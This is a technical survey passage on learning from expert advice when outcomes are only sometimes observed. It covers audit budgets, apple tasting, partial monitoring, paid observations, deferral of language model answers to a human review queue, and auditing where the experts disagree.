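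The result is theoretically striking, but the convergence is extremely slow. The product log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T is about 86 for a million rounds and 212 for a trillion. Even if a learner with ten experts knew T in advance and spread 212 audits evenly over the trillion rounds, the formula for ε would only limit its extra errors to about 15 per hundred rounds.

### When the best expert changes

An expert who understands this year's frauds may miss next year's. The best schedule of experts, which switches from one expert to another S times in total, is therefore a more demanding comparison than the best single expert.

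The learner can treat every possible schedule as an expert in its own right and apply the same theorem. It only has to replace ln N with the logarithm of the number of schedules, which is at most about

(S + 1) ln N + S ln(T/S) + S.

The first term accounts for choosing an expert for each stretch of the run, and the other two account for choosing when to change. For ten forecasters, 10,000 claims and five changes, the sum is about 57 instead of 2.3. The regret bound grows with the square root of this sum, so with 300 audits Audibert and Bubeck's version rises from 620 to about 3,080.

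The number of audits grows in proportion to the sum. A million claims with five changes and an average excess loss of 0.05 require about 64,000 audits, instead of the 1,842 given by m = 2 ln N / ε². The number also depends on the length of the run again, but only logarithmically. Some increase is unavoidable, because even with full feedback the regret against the best schedule can be of order √(T S ln N).

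Five changes among ten forecasters allow roughly 5 × 10²³ schedules, too many to keep a weight for each. The fixed share method gets the same guarantee with only N weights. After each round, the learner redistributes a small fraction of the total weight, about S/T, equally among all the experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that this produces exactly the same predictions as exponential weights over all schedules, if schedules with about S changes start with the most weight. The proof holds for any sequence of losses, so the learner can use losses estimated from audits. On unaudited rounds it only redistributes weight, so the current favourite's weight slowly shrinks until the next audit.

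Without sharing, an expert that starts badly can take too long to recover. Suppose one expert makes 1,000 more errors than another in the first 5,000 claims and 1,000 fewer in the next 5,000. Halfway through, the first expert has about 30 more audited errors and only 2.4% of the other's weight. Its weight catches up only at the end of the second half, when there are no claims left to use its advice on.

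The learner must also keep auditing throughout. If it used all 300 audits on the first 5,000 claims, and the forecaster it relied on most then became 20 percentage points worse than another, it would make about 1,000 avoidable errors with no way to detect them. A constant audit rate of 3% would give it about 150 outcomes from the second half. Early audits are enough only if the claims are independent draws from a source that never changes. In that case, Russo and colleagues show that a learner with a small budget can do all its auditing at the start and then commit to one choice, with regret of order T/√m up to logarithmic factors.

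If changes continue at a steady pace, the learner needs a fixed rate of audits instead of a fixed number. Suppose the best of ten forecasters changes once every thousand claims. To guarantee an average excess loss of 0.1, even with Audibert and Bubeck's constant, the learner has to audit about 51% of all claims. A learner with few audits can therefore track an expert pool that changes occasionally, but the theory provides little guarantee if the ranking of the experts keeps changing.

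### Losses that vary little

Most of the difficulty comes from the swings in the estimated losses, and those swings are partly avoidable. If a forecaster's loss is always close to 0.3, the learner can expect about 0.3 next time and only needs audits to correct that guess. Mitra and Gopalan estimate the loss in each round as

guess + (loss − guess) / q if the learner audits, and just the guess if it does not.

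This estimate is also unbiased. With a guess of 0.30, an actual loss of 0.33 and q = 3%, the estimate after an audit is 1.3, whereas dividing the whole loss by q would give 11. The guess is the average of a small random sample of the losses the learner has seen from that expert.

Their bound replaces one factor of T with the total variation Q, which is the sum, over all experts and rounds, of the squared difference between an expert's loss and its own average. The expected regret is at most about

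√(2QT ln N / m).

Suppose the ten forecasters give probabilities of fraud instead of yes-or-no answers, and every loss stays within 0.05 of that forecaster's average. Q is then at most 250, and the bound for 300 audits falls from 1,239 to about 196. The learner doesn't need to know Q in advance if it uses a second version of the algorithm, which starts with a high learning rate and halves it whenever the audited losses have differed too much from the guesses.

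The improvement disappears for ordinary yes-or-no answers. Ten forecasters who each err on 20% of claims have a total variation of about 16,000, which is more than T, and the new bound of about 1,570 is worse than the old one. With these answers, variation is low only when nearly every forecaster is almost always right or almost always wrong.

Adding up the variation of all N experts also seems wasteful, since the best one matters most. Mitra and Gopalan have a second bound that uses only the variation of the best expert, Q*. In their example, Q* and the number of audits are both about √T, and the order of the regret falls from T^(3/4) to √T. However, the bound limits the learning rate to 1/(162N), which in this example multiplies √T by at least 162 × N × ln(NT). With ten experts, the second bound becomes smaller than the first only after about 10¹⁸ rounds. The proof's constants are probably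 larger than necessary, but for now the result improves the rate of growth without improving the guarantee at realistic audit budgets.

They also prove a lower bound of order √(QT ln N / (Nm)). It confirms how regret must depend on Q and m, but it is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √N, and they leave open which bound is closer to the best achievable regret.

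## When acting decides whether the outcome is seen (1992 onwards)

In the games so far, the learner could choose to see the outcome of any round, whatever it had answered. In many decisions, though, the learner's action determines whether it sees the outcome. For example, an insurer might investigate every claim it believes is fraudulent and pay the rest without checking. It then learns when it has suspected an honest customer, but not when it has paid a fraudulent claim.

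### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, posed this problem for a learner who can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. A learner that declines every apple never eats a bad one, but it also never gets evidence against its policy, even if every apple it declines is good. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long therefore counted bad apples eaten and good apples declined separately. They took methods for the ordinary setting that could trade one kind of error for the other and converted them for apple tasting.

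To avoid getting stuck, the learner has to eat some apples that it expects to be bad. If it does this at random once in a hundred times, it eats at most about 100 bad ones out of 10,000. If it has been wrong about some kind of apple, it declines about 100 good ones of that kind on average before it finds out. With T apples, eating at a rate of 1/√T keeps both numbers near √T. According to *Apple Tasting* (2024), if one rule in the learner's collection is faultless, the expected number of mistakes under the best method either stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the collection.

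Nearly all methods for this problem relied on chance until Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, found a widely applicable one that tosses no coins. If the best of N experts errs k times, their learner makes a number of errors of order

√(T(k + log N)).

No deterministic learner can improve on this rate when N is between T and 2^T. The method combines exponential weights with a threshold. A simplified version works as follows for an insurer with N fraud rules, one of which is never wrong.

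1. Every rule starts with weight 1. The insurer investigates a claim if the rules that call it fraudulent have a total weight of at least N.
2. If the claim turns out to be honest, the insurer removes all the rules that called it fraudulent.
3. If the insurer pays a claim without looking, it multiplies the weight of every rule that called the claim fraudulent by 1 + η.

A rule that the insurer keeps overruling gains weight until the insurer has to test it. The total weight starts at N, each payment adds at most ηN, and each needless investigation removes at least N, so there can be at most 1 + ηT needless investigations. Each fraud that the insurer pays for raises the weight of the faultless rule, which can happen only about ln N / η times before that rule's weight alone triggers an investigation. With η = √(ln N / T), the needless investigations and paid frauds add up to about 2√(T ln N),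 or 526 for 1,000 rules and 10,000 claims.

If every rule sometimes errs, the insurer can halve weights instead of removing rules. But an opponent who can predict which claims will be investigated can make the best rule err on exactly those claims. After each halving, the insurer may have to pay for many more frauds before the best rule recovers its weight. This affects a randomised learner much less, and its errors grow like k + √(T log N). With 1,000 rules, 10,000 claims and k = 100, that is about 360 errors, ignoring constants, against about 1,030 for the deterministic learner.

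In all these versions an opponent decides which apple comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) object that nobody at a market has to buy a particular apple. They let the learner see all T apples first and choose the order, as a company might read all its job applications before deciding whom to interview. Suppose an apple is good if it is riper than some unknown cut-off. The learner can taste the apples from ripest to least ripe and stop at the first bad one, so it makes at most one mistake. If an opponent controls the order, it can keep presenting apples from the range where the cut-off might still lie, and the learner can do no better than guess.

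Choosing the order doesn't always help this much. If one rule in the collection makes no mistakes, the learner's number of mistakes may stay constant, grow no faster than log T, grow roughly like √T, or grow like T. If there is no such rule, only the last two rates are possible.

### Four rates of regret

Apple tasting is one case of partial monitoring, a general theory of repeated decisions in which the action determines what the learner sees. In each round, the learner picks an action and the opponent picks an outcome. Two tables, which both sides know in advance, give the loss and the feedback for each combination of action and outcome. The learner may not see its own loss. Regret here compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action, repeated in every round.

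*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes apple tasting from an orchard's point of view. Tasting an apple reveals its quality, but the orchard can no longer sell that apple.

| Action | Loss if the apple is rotten | Loss if the apple is healthy | What the orchard sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Taste | 0 | 1 | Whether it was rotten |

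Another of their examples is a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label. Asking costs as much as an error.

| Action | Loss if the email is spam | Loss if the email is legitimate | What the filter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify as spam | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Classify as legitimate | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Ask the user | 1 | 1 | The correct label |

The orchard's problem is much easier, because tasting is sometimes the right thing to do anyway. The hard sequences are those where about half the apples are rotten. Selling and tasting then lead to nearly the same number of errors, so the orchard can taste as often as it likes and make almost no extra errors. By contrast, when half the emails are spam, each question to the user adds half an error more than a guess would on average.

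Suppose the share of rotten apples, or of spam, differs from a half by a small amount δ. The learner needs about 1/δ² observations to tell which side of a half it is on. In the orchard, each observation adds about δ to the regret, so finding out adds about 1/δ in total, while never finding out adds about δT. The opponent can do the most damage when these two amounts are equal, which happens at δ = 1/√T and makes both √T. For the spam filter, each observation adds a roughly constant amount however small δ is, so finding out adds about 1/δ². That equals δT when δ = T^(−1/3), and the regret is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 464 for the spam filter and 100 for the orchard, and over a million rounds it is 10,000 and 1,000.

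Antos and colleagues proved that almost every game with two outcomes has one of four rates. In effect, they call two actions neighbours if the actions tie for best at some mix of outcomes.

| Class | Regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is never worse than any other |
| Easy | About √T | In every pair of neighbours, at least one action reveals the outcome |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Some pair of neighbours reveals nothing, but another action does |
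| Hopeless | T | No action reveals anything, and none is always best |

Finding these classes took a decade. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the problem in 2001 and showed that regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) in any game that isn't hopeless. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors lowered this bound to T^(2/3) and asked which games allow slower growth.

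With more than two outcomes, an action may reveal only part of what happened, and the condition for an easy game becomes more technical. The learner must be able to compare any two neighbouring actions without taking a clearly worse one. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) sets out the completed classification, in which the same four classes cover all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. A full classification of games with a continuous range of actions is still open, according to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023).

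### A price for each audit

The spam filter's T^(2/3) also follows from the regret bound for random audits. Instead of a fixed budget, suppose the learner can buy as many audits as it likes, and that each costs as much as c errors. With m audits its expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m), so its total cost is at most

T√(2 ln N / m) + cm.

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

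c = T√(2 ln N) / (2m^(3/2)),

and therefore

m = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3).

At this value the regret term is exactly twice the cost of the audits. The total is 3cm, which equals

3(cT² ln N / 2)^(1/3),

and this grows like T^(2/3). For ten forecasters and 10,000 claims, the formula gives the following values.

| Price of an audit, in errors | Best number of audits | Cost of the audits | Regret bound | Total |
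|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,258 | 226 | 452 | 677 |
| 1 | 486 | 486 | 973 | 1,459 |
| 10 | 105 | 1,048 | 2,096 | 3,144 |

If each audit counts as a hundred times as many errors, the learner should make about a twentieth as many audits. The budget of 300 would be the best choice if each audit counted as about 2.1 errors. The exact number of audits matters little: when each counts as one error, 300 audits bring the total to 1,539, only 5% above the minimum. The constant in the regret bound has a larger effect. With Audibert and Bubeck's tighter version, and each audit still counting as one error, the best number of audits falls from 486 to 306 and the total from 1,459 to 919.

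The best number of audits also grows like T^(2/3), so the insurer should check a smaller share of claims in a longer run. If each audit costs as much as one error, it would audit 4.9% of 10,000 claims but only 1% of a million, and the total cost per claim would fall from 0.15 to 0.03. With 10,000 claims and a price below about 0.011 errors per audit, the formula gives more audits than there are claims, so the insurer should check every claim.

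A learner may instead have to pay for each expert's loss separately. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) gives a regret, including payments, of order

(cN ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T ln N

for this case, where N is the number of options. The first term is what one gets by replacing c with cN in the formula above, since seeing all N losses now costs cN. The paper's lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors, so a cleverer choice of whom to observe can't remove the T^(2/3). That is the rate against an opponent. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives a method for paid observations that keeps a guarantee of this kind and automatically does better when the losses are independent random draws.

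### Seeing the answer before acting

An audit is worth more if the result arrives before the learner acts. In Russo and colleagues' moderation example, where the platform learns only from the m posts it sends to reviewers, the best possible regret is of order

min(T/√m, T²/m²).

A small number of reviews doesn't improve the order of the regret. Each review can prevent at most one error that the platform's best automatic rule would make, so m reviews prevent at most m errors. Learning from m reviews over T posts leaves a regret of order T/√m. For 10,000 posts and 300 reviews, that is about 577, ignoring constants, which is more than the 300 errors the reviews could prevent. The two are equal when m = T/√m, which gives m = T^(2/3), or about 464 reviews for 10,000 posts.

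Beyond that point one might expect the platform to beat its best automatic rule outright. However, the opponent can choose posts on which the best rule makes few avoidable errors, meaning errors that some other available decision would have avoided. Let D be the number of avoidable errors. Random reviews catch a share m/T of them, so the saving is about mD/T. A small D therefore limits the saving, but it also makes learning easier, because the estimated losses then vary less. Russo and colleagues' bound has roughly the form

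regret ≤ ln N / η + (ηT/m − m/T) × D.

The factor T/m inside the bracket comes from inverse-probability weighting. If the platform sets η = m²/T², the bracket is zero and the opponent gains nothing by changing D. Only T² ln N / m² remains. This is why reviews can divide the regret by a large factor even when there are very few of them compared with T, although they directly prevent at most m errors.

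If the platform also learns, after acting, what the right decision was on all the other posts, it doesn't need to scale up any losses. The same calculation with η = m/T then gives T ln N / m. Reviews begin to help when there are about √T of them, which is 100 for 10,000 posts. With 464 reviews, the order of the regret falls from 100 to about 22.

These gains require the platform to see how every possible decision would have turned out. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) considers a learner that sees only the result of the action it took, except when it asks which action is best. If the results of different actions are correlated, regret can still be of order √(T − m). With 10,000 posts and 1,000 reviews, that is about 95, compared with 100 without reviews, so the reviews barely help.

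### Language model answers and a queue for human review

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that either gives the user a language model's answer or sends the question to a human expert, who they assume is always right. The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only if it sends the question to the expert, and only after the expert has worked through the questions ahead of it.

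The learner here judges a single source but has to learn how far to trust it at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues measure confidence by having the model answer every question 20 times and counting how many answers agree with the most common one. This gives K = 21 levels, including one for questions the model gives no usable answer to. Agreement is an unreliable guide to accuracy. On medical exam questions, the small open model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed.

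In the main experiments, the system receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a human review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. A learner would have more reason to ask a mentor first where a single error could be a disaster. If the human answered at once, the system should send the human every question that the model has less than a 75% chance of getting right. With a queue, each new question also delays later ones, so the best threshold is lower and falls further as the queue grows. In the experiments, the human finishes a question in 35% of rounds, and the best threshold never exceeds about 69%. Regret compares the system's total penalty with that of a system that knows the model's accuracy at every level from the start.

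### An estimate that stops its own checks

The obvious method is to estimate the model's accuracy at each level from the reviews so far and act as if the estimate were correct. Suppose the human answers at once and the model is right 60% of the time at some level, so the system should always send those questions to the human. There is a 60% chance that the model is right on the first question reviewed, which makes the estimate 100%. The system then accepts every later answer at that level, sees no more outcomes there, and never corrects the estimate. On average, accepting an answer adds 0.15 more loss than a review, or 1,500 over 10,000 questions.

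An estimate that is too low does much less harm. The system then sends more questions to the human, and the reviews bring the estimate back up. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate. For each level, they take the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

n × kl(h, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where n is the number of completed reviews, h is the share of them in which the model was right, and

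kl(h, q) = h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))

measures how badly an accuracy of q would fit the results. Before the first review, the estimate is zero.

For 100,000 questions, the right-hand side is about 14. After one correct answer the pessimistic estimate is almost zero, and the model needs 49 correct answers in a row before it reaches 75%, which a model with 60% accuracy would almost never manage. This caution increases the loss when the model is reliable. At 90% accuracy, the system needs about 193 reviews before it starts to accept answers. Each review adds 0.15 more loss than accepting would, for a total of about 29.

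The number of reviews needed grows only with ln T, which explains the regret bound. If the accuracy at every level differs from the relevant thresholds by at least γ, regret is of order

K log T / γ.

A level very close to a threshold needs many more reviews, but each unnecessary one adds very little regret, so the regret is at most of order √(KT) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. As in the orchard, the action that reveals the outcome has almost the same expected loss as the alternative in exactly the cases that are hard to tell apart. The queue adds little to the bound because it can hold only a fixed number of questions. Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match both rates in their dependence on T, up to logarithmic factors for the worst-case rate.

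They tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, with three Qwen models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Each run had 100,000 questions, and at most eight could wait in the queue. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs for four of the nine combinations of question type and model. A wrong answer counts as 1.

| Model and questions | Pessimistic | Less cautious version | Plain estimate | Agreement taken as accuracy | Pessimistic, ignores the queue |
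|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, competition mathematics | 299 | 115 | 1,141 | 102 | 23,363 |

The averages for the plain estimate hide how widely its regret varied between runs. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on competition mathematics, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending on how lucky the first few answers at each level were. In all nine combinations, runs that sent fewer questions to the human had much higher regret. The less cautious pessimistic method showed neither this spread nor this pattern.

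Treating agreement as accuracy, without learning anything, beat the standard pessimistic method on some of the mathematics questions. This works only where agreement matches accuracy fairly well, and even there regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of questions. Between 10,000 and 100,000 questions, regret grew about tenfold for this method and for the plain estimate, but by 1.6 to 4.4 times for the two pessimistic methods. The less cautious of those two had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations.

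Ignoring the queue was often the worst mistake. In a separate test on medical questions, the human finished a question in only 20% of rounds. Methods that ignored waiting times kept the queue full about half the time, and their regret was more than 200 times that of the less cautious pessimistic method. The difference disappeared when the human answered every question immediately.

The questions in these experiments are random draws from fixed collections, so the model's accuracy at each level never changes. In practice, an update to the model or a new kind of question could lower it. If the standard method has already stopped sending questions at that level to the human, no review will reveal the drop. The less cautious version eventually sends another question, because its margin of caution widens as unreviewed questions accumulate. But after 100 reviews with 90% correct answers and a threshold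 of 75%, the next review comes only after about 140,000 questions at that level.

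## Checking where the experts disagree (2013 onwards)

The 2005 learner audits every claim with the same probability, regardless of what the forecasters say, so it wastes many of its audits. Suppose all ten forecasters call a claim honest and the investigator finds fraud. The learner then multiplies all ten weights by the same factor, so each forecaster's share of the total stays the same and the audit doesn't change the learner's later answers. The claim also adds nothing to the learner's regret, because the best forecaster made the same error.

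An audit can change the learner's later answers only if the experts disagreed. Helmbold and Panizza's learner already skipped rounds on which its whole list agreed, because a faultless expert on the list guaranteed that the shared answer was right. Without a faultless expert, the experts may all agree on a wrong answer, but the outcome still cannot help to rank them.

### Auditing only when someone dissents

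In *Active Learning with Expert Advice*, Zhao, Hoi and Zhuang (2013) let the experts give probabilities. An expert who puts the chance of fraud at 70% loses 0.3 if the claim is fraudulent and 0.7 if it is honest. The learner forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. It audits the claim whenever any two experts differ by more than δ, and otherwise skips the audit.

An opponent can predict these audits, which was fatal in the earlier games, but here it gains little. On a skipped round the learner's forecast is within δ of every expert's, so the round adds at most δ to the regret, whatever the outcome. On the audited rounds the learner is running ordinary exponential weights with full feedback. Adding the two parts gives

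regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8 + δ(T − Q),

where Q is the number of audits. (Zhao and colleagues' own proof overlooks that the skipped losses also affect forecasts on audited rounds, but this argument gives the same bound.) With yes-or-no answers, two experts either agree completely or not at all. The learner can then set δ to zero and keep the full-feedback bound while auditing only when someone dissents.

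However, the theorem does not limit Q. If one expert contradicts the others on every claim, the learner must audit every claim, even after that expert's weight has fallen almost to zero.

Zhao and colleagues trained five simple classifiers on a fifth of each of nine datasets and used them as experts on the rest. With δ = 0.2, the learner audited between 11% and 77% of rounds. Its regret was close to that of a learner that saw every outcome, and on all nine datasets it was lower than that of a learner that audited about as many rounds at random. The largest reduction in audits was on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, with about 6,500 rounds.

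| Learner | Share of rounds audited | Regret, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every outcome | 100% | 31 |
| Audits when the experts disagree | 10.6% | 34 |
| Audits at random | 10.8% | 102 |

The bound for the second learner is about 1,230, nearly all of it from the term δ(T − Q), so the theorem does little to explain the result. The comparison with random audits may also be too favourable. All the learners used the same learning rate, and the one with random audits apparently did not divide its audited losses by the audit probability, which would have made it learn about nine times more slowly than it should have.

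### When a few disagreements settle the matter

How much checking a learner can avoid depends on how the experts' disagreements overlap. In *Active Hedge*, Kumar, Abernethy and Saligrama (2022) measure this overlap with a number called compactness (ζ). For each group of experts, they count the rounds on which at least two members disagree, and divide by the number of rounds on which the group's most frequently disagreeing pair disagrees. This ratio is at least 1, and ζ is its largest value over all groups.

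The table shows two sets of four experts, A to D, on four claims.

| Claim | Specialists: A, B, C, D | Different cut-offs: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no, no, no | yes, yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | no, yes, no, no | no, yes, yes, yes |
| 3 | no, no, yes, no | no, no, yes, yes |
| 4 | no, no, no, yes | no, no, no, yes |

Each specialist suspects a different claim. As a group, the four disagree on all four claims, but any two disagree on only two, so ζ is 2. With 100 such specialists and 100 claims, it would be 50. In the second set, the claims are ordered from most to least suspicious, and the experts differ only in the cutoff they use. The group disagrees on claims 2, 3 and 4, and so do A and D on their own, so ζ is 1.

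A low ζ helps once the learner has narrowed the list to experts who rarely differ from the best one. Any two of these experts also rarely differ from each other, and ζ limits the number of rounds in which any of them disagree. The learner works in two phases.

1. It repeatedly picks random rounds on which the remaining experts disagree, answers them, audits them, and drops the experts with too many errors. The standard gets stricter each time.
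2. It plays all other rounds in their original order. It audits every round that the remaining experts dispute, and otherwise gives their common answer.

Let L* be the number of errors the best expert makes. If L* is at most T/(10ζ), then with high probability the learner's regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N, the same bound as with full feedback. The learner audits on the order of ζL* + ζ outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. So if the experts are compact and one of them makes almost no errors, the learner can leave most outcomes unchecked.

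To achieve this, the learner must know every expert's prediction for every round before the start, and in the first phase it must be able to jump ahead to rounds of its choice. It could do neither in the earlier games. Kumar and colleagues imagine people queuing for one of two vaccines after handing in their genetic profiles. The company may call a few informative people to the front, but must then serve everyone else in order. If the learner couldn't jump ahead, an opponent could put all the informative rounds at the end, when knowing the best expert no longer helps, and the worst-case lower bound for random audits would apply again.

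With the theorem's settings, the first phase is a small share of the run only when the run is very long. For ten forecasters, 10,000 claims, 100 errors by the best forecaster, ζ = 1 and 95% confidence, it requires at least 3,500 random picks. In the experiments, which used tuned settings with 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the first phase took less than 2% of the rounds, and the learner audited fewer than 10% overall. The learner did well even with specialists, who have high ζ, because dropping a specialist also settles the claims that only that specialist disputed.

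### An audit rate that follows the weights

Castro and colleagues return to the usual game, in which rounds arrive one at a time and in a fixed order. They ask how low the probability of an audit can be in a given round without weakening the bound the learner would have with full feedback.

The calculation is simplest with a faultless expert. As in the 1997 game, the learner follows the majority of its list, and r is the share of the list in the minority. With n experts on the list, the full-feedback limit is log₂ n further errors. Suppose the majority is wrong. The learner makes one error, and if it audits, the list shrinks to rn experts. To stay within the limit on average, it needs

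1 + q log₂(rn) + (1 − q) log₂ n ≤ log₂ n,

which simplifies to

q ≥ 1 / log₂(1/r).

If the majority is right, the learner has made no error and the limit holds for any audit probability q. The learner should therefore audit every time the experts on the list split evenly, half the time when a quarter of them dissent, and 10% of the time when one in a thousand does.

A refinement halves the limit on expected errors. If the minority is larger than a quarter of the list, the learner always audits but sometimes gives the minority's answer. With 1,024 experts, the expected number of errors is then at most five instead of ten, and no method can guarantee fewer, even with full feedback.

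Without a faultless expert, the learner goes back to exponential weights. Let A be the share of the weight behind yes, which is also the probability that the learner answers yes. It audits with probability

q = min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1)

and, as before, divides each audited loss by q. Its expected regret is then at most

ln N / η + ηT / 8,

exactly the bound for a learner that sees every outcome.

To see why, suppose that yes is wrong. The learner's expected loss is A. If it audits, the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − A + A exp(−η/q). In the proof this shrinkage offsets the loss, and the full-feedback bound leaves room for a remainder of η/8 per round. So the learner needs

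A + (q/η) ln(1 − A + A exp(−η/q)) ≤ η/8,

and the same with A and 1 − A exchanged, in case no is wrong. For small η, the left-hand side is close to

ηA(1 − A) / (2q),

which is at most η/8 when q is at least 4A(1 − A). The extra η/3 covers the error in this approximation.

The quantity A(1 − A) is the variance of the experts' losses, weighted by how much the learner trusts each expert. The full-feedback bound uses its largest possible value, 1/4, in every round. When most of the weight is on one side, the variance is smaller, so the learner can audit less often.

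For ten forecasters and 10,000 claims, η is 0.043 and the rule gives the following values.

| Weight behind one answer (A) | Audit probability (q) | An audited error counts as | Weight an expert loses for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 error | 4% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 2.7 errors | 11% |
| 0.99 | 5.4% | 19 errors | 55% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 70 errors | 95% |

If the weight were split 99 to 1 on every claim, the learner would make about 540 audits and its regret bound would be 107. If it made the same number of audits at a constant rate, Audibert and Bubeck's bound would be about 460.

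However, the learner can no longer choose the number of audits in advance, as it can with random audits, where the regret depends on that number. Here it fixes the regret bound, and the number of audits depends on how much the experts disagree. If the weight were split 90 to 10 on every claim, the learner would make about 3,740 audits. The insurer's 300 would be enough only if about 99.6% of the weight were on one side on a typical claim.

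### How many audits the learner makes

The rule saves audits if the weight soon gathers on one expert. Castro and colleagues therefore assume that one expert is better than every other by at least Δ in expected loss per round. (The best expert may start badly, as long as its average lead reaches Δ early enough.) The expected number of audits is then at most

50 / (ηΔ²) × ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1.

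The first term covers the rounds before the best expert stands out, all of which count as audited in the proof. After that, the audit probability is very likely at most 4η/3, which accounts for a little under half of the second term. The rest covers the small chance that the probability stays higher, and rounding up in the proof. With the usual η = √(8 ln N / T), both terms grow like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of audits is of order √T/Δ².

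The constants in the bound are large. Suppose T = 50,000, N = 225 and Δ = 0.5, an enormous gap at which the best expert might err on 10% of rounds and every other expert on at least 60%. With η at about 0.0294, the first term is about 76,900 and the second about 4,400, for a total of more than 81,000 audits in a game of 50,000 rounds. The bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 147,000 rounds. It allows audits on 42% of rounds in a game of a million, and on 5% in a game of a hundred million. With a gap of 0.1, it guarantees no saving before roughly 146 million rounds. The proven saving is therefore asymptotic, and experiments are needed to determine whether the rule saves anything in a run of ordinary length.

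Castro and colleagues ran a simulation with the same T and N. In each round, the computer draws a number x between 0 and 1. The outcome is more likely to be yes as x rises, and the chance passes 50% at x = 0.5. Each of the 225 experts says yes if x is above their own cut-off. The cut-offs are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the best expert has a cut-off of 0.5. In the harder version, the chance of a yes outcome at x = 0.6 is 55%, and the best expert errs on 37.5% of rounds. In the easier version, the chance at x = 0.6 is 66%, and the best expert errs on 26% of rounds.

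Over 500 runs of each version, the learner's average regret was slightly higher than with full feedback and far below the guaranteed maximum of 368. It audited a small fraction of the rounds, and fewer in the easier version. As the number of audits grew, its regret per round fell at about the best known rate for a learner that can choose any x and ask for the outcome there. Castro and colleagues have no proof that it achieves this rate, and say their regret bounds are too loose to prove it.

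The learner saves audits here because it doesn't need to find the single best expert. Once most of the weight is on experts with cut-offs near 0.5, those experts agree on nearly every round. They are the experts with different cut-offs from the compactness example, for whom ζ is 1. The gap Δ cannot explain the saving. Two experts with neighbouring cut-offs disagree on only one round in 224, and on those rounds the outcome is nearly a coin toss. The gap between the best expert and the next is therefore about 0.0002 in the easier version and 0.00001 in the harder one. For gaps this small, the audit bound is hundreds of billions or more.

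The simulation also shows why the weights matter. The expert with a cut-off of 0 always says yes and the one with a cut-off of 1 always says no. A learner that audited whenever any two experts disagreed would therefore have audited all 50,000 rounds.

### Disagreements that teach nothing

Experts can also keep disagreeing without helping the learner choose between them. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the outcomes alternate. Neither expert is better than the other, so their weights stay almost equal and the learner audits all 10,000 rounds, saving nothing. The lower bound for random audits implies that any rule with the same regret bound must also save nothing on some sequences.

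With other losses, disagreement can even be a reason to audit less. For squared error, averaging several different forecasts often gives a better forecast than any one expert's. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, prove that with full feedback their learner has a regret of at most

32 ln N − ½ × (sum of squared differences between its forecasts and the best expert's),

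for forecasts between −1 and 1. If these differences are large, the learner is outperforming the best expert and can afford to miss some outcomes. Their audit rule uses this to observe fewer losses while keeping the optimal bound on expected regret.

Conversely, rounds on which all experts give the same answer can still matter if the learner cares about more than the answer. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared classifiers in 108 settings. Knowing the outcomes on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to find the most accurate one, but never enough when they also had to rank their answers by confidence. For example, if two forecasters call the same two claims honest but each is surer about a different one, an audit that exposes one claim as fraudulent favours the forecaster who was less sure of it.

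### Errors that all experts share

Suppose the ten forecasters agree on 8,000 of the 10,000 claims and are all wrong on 400 of those. No choice of weights could have avoided these errors. They don't add to the learner's regret, because the best forecaster makes them too, but the insurer still pays 400 fraudulent claims.

A learner that audits by disagreement will rarely find this out. At the rule's lowest rate of 1.4%, it would check about 114 of the 8,000 claims and see about six of the 400 errors. Some rules never audit such rounds. For example, *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets the audit probability to zero when all the candidate language models give identical answers.

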